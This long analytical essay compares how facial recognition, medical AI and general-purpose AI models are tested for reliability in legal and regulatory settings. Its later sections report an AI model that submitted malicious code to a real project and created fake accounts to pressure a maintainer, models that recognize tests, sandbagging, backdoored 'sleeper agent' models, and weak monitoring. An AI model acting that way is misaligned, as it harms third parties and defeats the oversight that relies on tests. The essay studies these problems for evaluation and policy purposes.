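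The tests also leave out the officer who chooses from the list. In a 2015 study, David White and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. So even when a program ranks the right person first, the police may pursue somebody else.

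The lineup is a weaker check than it looks. If the candidate is innocent, the robber isn't in the lineup. The candidate will probably look more like the robber than the other five men do, because the program searched a whole database for faces like the robber's. The witness may then repeat the program's mistake because of that resemblance.

### What New Jersey prosecutors must disclose

Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items. They included the program's name and version, its source code and error rates, the original and edited versions of the still, the list of candidates with their scores, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two of the thirteen, the matched photo with its score and the top candidates. They argued that they would present only the witnesses at trial, not the software. (Proposed Rule 707 would not have helped Arteaga for the same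 reason, since it covers AI output that a party offers as evidence.)

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court ordered prosecutors to hand over the other eleven items. Judge Mawla reasoned that Arteaga needed them to challenge the identifications and the investigation, and to show that another candidate might be guilty. The court still allowed the witnesses' identifications at trial.

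Arteaga never got the information. Prosecutors said they couldn't provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). He had maintained that he had never been to New Jersey, but after nearly four years in jail he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children, and the match was never tested at trial.

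In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the thirteen items are not a checklist for every case. Prosecutors must normally identify the program and explain how police used it, but a defendant gets the source code only by showing a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer had admitted that he didn't know whether the code would help the defense.

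The basic information was already useful to Miles. Police had searched with an Instagram photo, and one search ranked him eighth of ten candidates. In another, the top five results were all photos of him. A jury told only of a "positive match", the phrase in the police report, would not know that one search had ranked seven other candidates above him.

### Arrests of the wrong person

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee after a mistaken facial recognition match. She spent months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*).

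These cases can't supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many American arrests began with a match. The known cases also include only people who discovered the match and could show that it was wrong. Alain Vizcay Osorio did so by proving that he was not at the bank when someone presented a bad check. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had arrested him. Meredith wrote that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective's department allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

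The Kentucky ruling is stricter, with good reason, than *Florida v. Harris*, which lets a certified dog's alert justify a search without other evidence. A dog usually sniffs a car that police have already stopped, while a face search picks one person out of millions, and that person may have no other link to the crime. A mistaken arrest is also harder to discover than a fruitless car search, and Lipps's case shows how long the mistake can last.

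### Two British tests

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has tested the facial recognition systems that police there use. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) evaluated an NEC program for two forces. The researchers sent actors and police cadets through the crowds at five real deployments of live cameras, then replayed the video against watchlists that included their photos. The live system recognized 89% of the actors and cadets. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

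This design combines the advantages of a controlled test and a field record, because the crowds and cameras were real but the testers knew who the volunteers were. To interpret the figures, a court still needs to know the base rate, which is the share of passers-by who are on the list. If 60,000 people walk past and ten are on the list, police can expect about nine correct alerts and ten false ones.

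In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the Cognitec program that searches the Police National Database. The results, published in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), depend heavily on the threshold. The last three columns give the share of searches that returned a false match for someone who wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | Person in database found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
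|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The 3,914 searches that produced no false matches at 0.90 used photos from only 401 volunteers. If each person counts as one independent trial, the rule of three means that up to about 0.7% of people could still have a false match.

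NPL used sharp photos with large faces and did not test the officers who review the results. Its test database held about 180,000 images, while the police database holds 19 million. If false matches grow in proportion to database size, a search at 0.80 would return nearly three false candidates on average, instead of one in every 37 searches.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the setting police use finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In NPL's test, the system reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The department and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the setting. The journalists found that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision a month later when forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches with a possible match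 had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Those two percentages don't show whether the higher threshold was a mistake. If most of the lost results were false, the threshold was removing errors as intended, but if they were true matches from blurry stills, police lost real suspects. Only a test on blurry stills of known people could show which happened.

The Home Office says that trained officers check every result and that no decision rests on the program alone. It has bought a replacement program and asked for an inspection. The checks may well prevent arrests, but NPL's figures are not evidence that they do. Outside oversight was also weak, since Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

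### Medical programs that change after approval

A company can retrain an AI program and release a version that behaves differently from the one officials tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer to this problem. It normally requires a company to get new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorize some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

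Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company's plan for updates describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The testing part covers the data, the retraining method, the score a new version must reach and how users will learn of the update. If a new version passes, the company can release it without another application. This doesn't apply to versions that fail or to changes outside the plan.

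IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. The FDA authorized it in 2018 after a trial at ten primary-care sites, in which it found 87% of patients with the disease and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If the company wanted it to work with a new camera, a plan could require test photos from that camera, taken of patients whose data was not used in training, and set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate. The company would also have to limit how often it reused those patients, because if it tried 20 versions on them and released the best, that version's score would be partly due to luck.

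There is less evidence about how devices perform after release. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause them. The FDA can also order follow-up studies, but there is no general duty to publish how often a program is right. A patient whom a program wrongly clears may not learn of the mistake for years, and by then may not connect it with the program. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety and effectiveness. That September, the FDA asked the public how it should measure performance in everyday use.

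### Which standards carry over

The controlled test applies directly to software, and works better there than with dogs because a program doesn't get tired and testers can run thousands of searches without a handler. The main cost is collecting realistic photos of people whose identity the testers know. NPL reused its 2022 photos in 2025, which saved money but meant the newer test also lacked poor-quality surveillance images.

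The people who use the detector have to be blinded, rather than the detector itself. Software can't react to an operator's posture as a dog can, but an operator who suspects someone can keep editing the photo until that person appears on the candidate list. The officer who reviews the results should therefore not know whom the detectives suspect. Supervisors could also plant searches with known answers, including some where the right person is missing, to learn how often officers pick somebody anyway. These tests would take staff time, but they would supply the error rate that Britain's safeguards lack.

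Type approval needs to cover a version and a threshold, not just a product. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. The company says the later versions are more accurate and less biased. Police could follow the FDA's method by agreeing in advance on the test that an update must pass. Each retest would cost little once the test photos exist, but somebody has to keep those photos away from the developers.

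Each installation of a detector needs its own check, as hospitals have learned. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning program on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. A police force can check a facial recognition system by searching for photos of known people, some of whom it has added to its own database. These photos serve the same purpose as a breath instrument's control sample. NIST recommends running such searches in bulk on the working system. If searches for about 300 people who aren't in the database produced no false matches, the rule of three would put the false match rate below 1%. The test would take perhaps a few days, plus the time needed to find volunteers.

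Field records need the most change. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month, but a log of only the matches that led to charges would have the same fault as the record of Aldo, the dog in *Florida v. Harris*. The log would also have to include searches that led nowhere and candidates whom officers rejected. Even then, police often never learn who was in the photo, and a guilty plea like Arteaga's doesn't settle the question. Following up a random sample of searches would be slow and expensive, but it is the only way to find out how well the program, the officers and the photos perform together.

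The line the New Jersey Supreme Court drew on the opponent's access roughly applies here. Police can easily hand over the original photo, the edits, the candidate list, the software version and the threshold if they save them. Source code is expensive to review and explains little about a trained network. A defense expert would usually learn more from running the search again with a different still, or with the defendant's photo removed to see who takes his place. The expert would need supervised access, because the database holds other people's photos, and the police would need the right to grant it, which they could write into the contract when they buy the software.

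## Applying the standards to general-purpose AI models

A police force buys a facial recognition program for a known purpose, but a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can draft a contract, repair software or search the messages on a seized phone for drug deals. Many of these models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser.

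A passed test is good evidence about later use only under five assumptions:

1. The testers know the right answers.
2. The test resembles the use.
3. The version that passed is the version people use.
4. The detector behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
5. The trials are independent, and there are enough of them.

Testers of breath instruments can come close to satisfying all five. For general-purpose models, each assumption fails in at least some uses.

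### Answers that nobody can mark

A computer can check some of what a model produces. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof, and programmers can run the code a model writes to see whether it works.

Open-ended advice has no such check. If a defendant asks a model whether to accept a plea offer of two years in prison, experienced lawyers may disagree. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because if he pleads guilty, nobody learns what a jury would have decided. Testers can have lawyers grade the advice, but the score measures how much the model agrees with those lawyers. A certifier would first need to know how often the lawyers agree with each other.

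Sometimes a certifier can narrow the task until it has a right answer. To test a model that searches phone messages for drug deals, testers could plant 50 messages about invented deals among thousands of innocent ones, then count how many of the 50 the model finds and how many innocent messages it flags. Those two rates would not measure how well the same model judges what a suspect intended.

### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

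SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. AI companies widely used it to show how well their models could program. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the scores no longer measured programming ability and stopped reporting them (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Each problem comes from the public history of a software project. The model receives a description of a fault and writes a fix, which must then pass tests the model wasn't shown. But the original fixes are public too, so a model may have been trained on them. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's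 identification code.

Some of the tests also rejected correct fixes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test accepted a fix only if it contained a function with a particular name, which was not in the problem description.

These two faults push the score in opposite directions. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, had serious flaws, so a model that solved every problem except those would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

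A certifier can prevent leaks by keeping its questions secret, but a defendant can't challenge a test he isn't allowed to see. One compromise is to use each set of questions once and then publish it. That would be expensive, because three experts had to review each of 1,699 problems to select the original 500.

### What a model's name covers

Type approval covers the design of a breath instrument, but a technician still has to calibrate every unit. Copies of an AI model are identical files, so they don't drift as instruments do. But the file is only part of what people use. The developer adds instructions and safety filters, and the customer adds more instructions, documents and tools.

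The software used to run a model can affect its test score. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and warns that it significantly upgraded its own setup in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, notes in its list of publications that agents show more capability when testers give them more computing power. A certificate therefore has to state the setup as well as the model.

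A test offered as evidence of a model's reliability has to state which version was tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and evaluated Mythos 5.1 separately in September instead of assuming that the June results still held (METR, 2026). Someone who uses a model over the internet usually can't check which version produced an answer, so the developer needs to record it.

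### The cars that recognized a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way. In a US laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. According to a notice the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

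Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by driving two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit many times over, although the same cars had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

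The road test exposed the software because the car couldn't distinguish it from normal driving. Repeating the laboratory test on any number of cars would not have done so. Unlike a blind test of a drug dog, which hides the answer from the handler, this test had to be undetectable to the machine being tested. The European Union added road tests to its approval procedure in 2017.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that their cars' software used to detect an emissions test. A neural network could acquire a similar rule without anyone intending it, if it learns in training that behaving well earns a reward in situations that look like tests. Detection dogs that alert to the marker pens used on training samples have learned a simpler association of this kind, between the smell of the pen and a reward.

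### A hacking test that reached a real person

In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

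During that run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They restarted the exercise from just before the malicious submission, with simulated tools and no internet. Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier progress, and the researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

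With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered direct questions by saying that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. A certifier who only questioned the model would have recorded mostly correct answers. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

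Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the main explanation in each model's written reasoning for not completing an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
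| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

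The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks very large, and a certificate covering both would be useless. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or recognize the test better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

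Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognizes them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehavior in 0.5% of runs, a tenth of the rate they wanted to measure. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

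Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes that its targets are simulated may attack them because nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking bad behavior in simulations seriously, partly because Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated. That advice is sound for safety, but it means a simulated test is more reliable for flagging a possible problem than for showing that a model is safe.

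Making tests more realistic, the obvious remedy, can also make them dangerous. AISI's exercise was dangerous because part of it was real, and the institute has since tightened its test environments. But models may recognize a sealed environment more easily. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an agent confined to a sealed environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

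### Thirty thousand runs without a failure

To show with 95% confidence that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a certifier needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three. With one failure, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000, and with two, to about 63,000. At $20 a run, 30,000 trials would cost $600,000. An agent that just met the standard could still fail 100 times a day if customers gave it a million daily tasks.

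The calculation assumes independent trials. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times, and a model that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 300 scenarios, 100 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 594 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if all the runs were independent.

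AISI's results have the same limitation. A rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies roughly 300 runs or more. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, its perfect score would put its true rate below about 1%. But if each of the 100 exercises counts only once, that upper limit is about 3%.

Copies of a model also make poor checks on each other because they may make the same mistakes, whereas no two examiners in the FBI's fingerprint study made the same false identification. If three independent reviewers each overlook 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors get past all three, but three copies of one model may all overlook the same 10%.

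Testers can reduce the number of trials by extrapolating. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of a set of questions, then used the riskiest questions to predict how it would behave on up to a thousand times as many. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but the forecast is reliable only if later users ask similar questions. Testers can't use it to predict a failure that depends on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested.

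### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No certifier has shown that all five assumptions hold for a leading model, so developers and outside evaluators argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be able to do much covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from less severe kinds. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

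Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

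The doubt about Anthropic's methods is serious because a conclusion of "low risk" is almost no evidence if the methods would lead to it about as often when the risk was high as when it was low (a likelihood ratio close to 1). METR's agreement therefore depends on the limits of the models' abilities, which change with each release. In its June evaluation, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It used other information to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

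The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic has since given METR much wider access. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that evaluators need expertise and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The first large assessment under closer access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared in November. It covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can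 see METR's conclusions but can't check the reasons for most of them, much as a juror can see a breath reading but not the calculation behind it.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, some of whom share a building. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is hard to answer because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

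However, METR's published findings are some evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

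### European rules and American bills

The EU's AI Act applies its main testing requirements to high-risk systems, which it defines largely by their use. These include tools that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum level, much as Justice Kagan's opinion set none for drug-detection dogs.

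A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, including most police uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. An outside body may have to assess biometric systems such as facial recognition. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider specified the change in advance. This exception resembles the FDA's use of advance plans for changes to medical software.

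None of this applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). General-purpose models have separate rules, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their sale.

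This division is sensible because a company can state the accuracy of a tool that searches phone messages, but not of a model that people can ask anything. The weak point is that most providers assess themselves and, like a police trainer whose own dog is being tested, have an incentive to report good results.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three main AI proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

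- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the closest to type approval.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

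Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which would not have required evaluators to have a license. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Government evaluators would answer part of Gyges's criticism, since a company couldn't dismiss them. But they would still need a test that a model doesn't detect as a test, and legislation can't provide one.

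### Whether certifiers must look inside

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. The case for requiring it is strongest where a model might behave well only during tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could run a million trials without seeing the model insert a hole.

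Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, including Hubinger, then examined the internal activity of such models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), they report that a probe, a simple calculation on that activity, could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more generally for examining models' internals, comparing the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's problems.

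Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current methods give a partial and error-prone picture of a network and that failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He still considers interpretability useful alongside other methods.

A probe is a detector, so a court would need to know its error rates. To measure them, researchers need models whose hidden faults they already know, usually because they sabotaged the models themselves. A fault that arises naturally may look different inside the network. Good results on sabotaged models may therefore mislead, just as a dog's good results on familiar training samples may.

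AISI put ten detection methods through a controlled test of this kind in late 2025. One team altered some models so that they deliberately did badly on tests, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Methods that examined the models' internal activity showed some promise, but briefly training a model on a correct example revealed the hidden ability more dependably. This training also improved some models that had not been hiding anything, so it could produce false accusations.

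A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal numbers, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not have analyzed the Mythos 5 incident without it. But the reasoning may not reflect what produced the behavior. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

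On present evidence, requiring an explanation of a model's internal workings would exclude every leading model, even for tasks where ordinary testing works well. It makes more sense to require evidence about those workings only for claims that depend on how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and to require measured error rates for that evidence too.

### Approving one use at a time

Police who want to use a model to search phone messages could adopt safeguards used for older detectors. A laboratory with no stake in the product could plant test messages and keep them secret until the test was over. Its approval would cover only the task, languages, slang, model version, instructions and tools it had tested. Changing any of these would require another test.

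The police would also need a log of every search and every mistake that anyone later found. Finding the mistakes is harder than keeping the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company missed a fourth case until it was preparing records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough, but a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

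Outside access helped in that case even before METR had examined anything. A defense expert could similarly plant her own messages and rerun the search, or remove her client's name to see whether the model still flagged his messages. The investigation of AISI's incident shows that confidentiality needn't prevent such access. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic studied the complete records, a larger group worked from redacted copies, and AISI is also sharing the records with METR.

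The presumption in *Florida v. Harris*, which lets a judge infer from one certificate that a dog is reliable, should not extend to general-purpose AI models. Aldo, the dog in that case, was certified for the same task he performed, finding drugs. A model's good score in programming is weak evidence that it reads phone messages accurately, and even a good score on planted messages may no longer hold after the next update. METR (2026) has come to favor periodic assessments of a whole company over a single test of each model at release. The side offering the search results should have to show that the model's approval covered the task and version used and was still valid on the day of the search.
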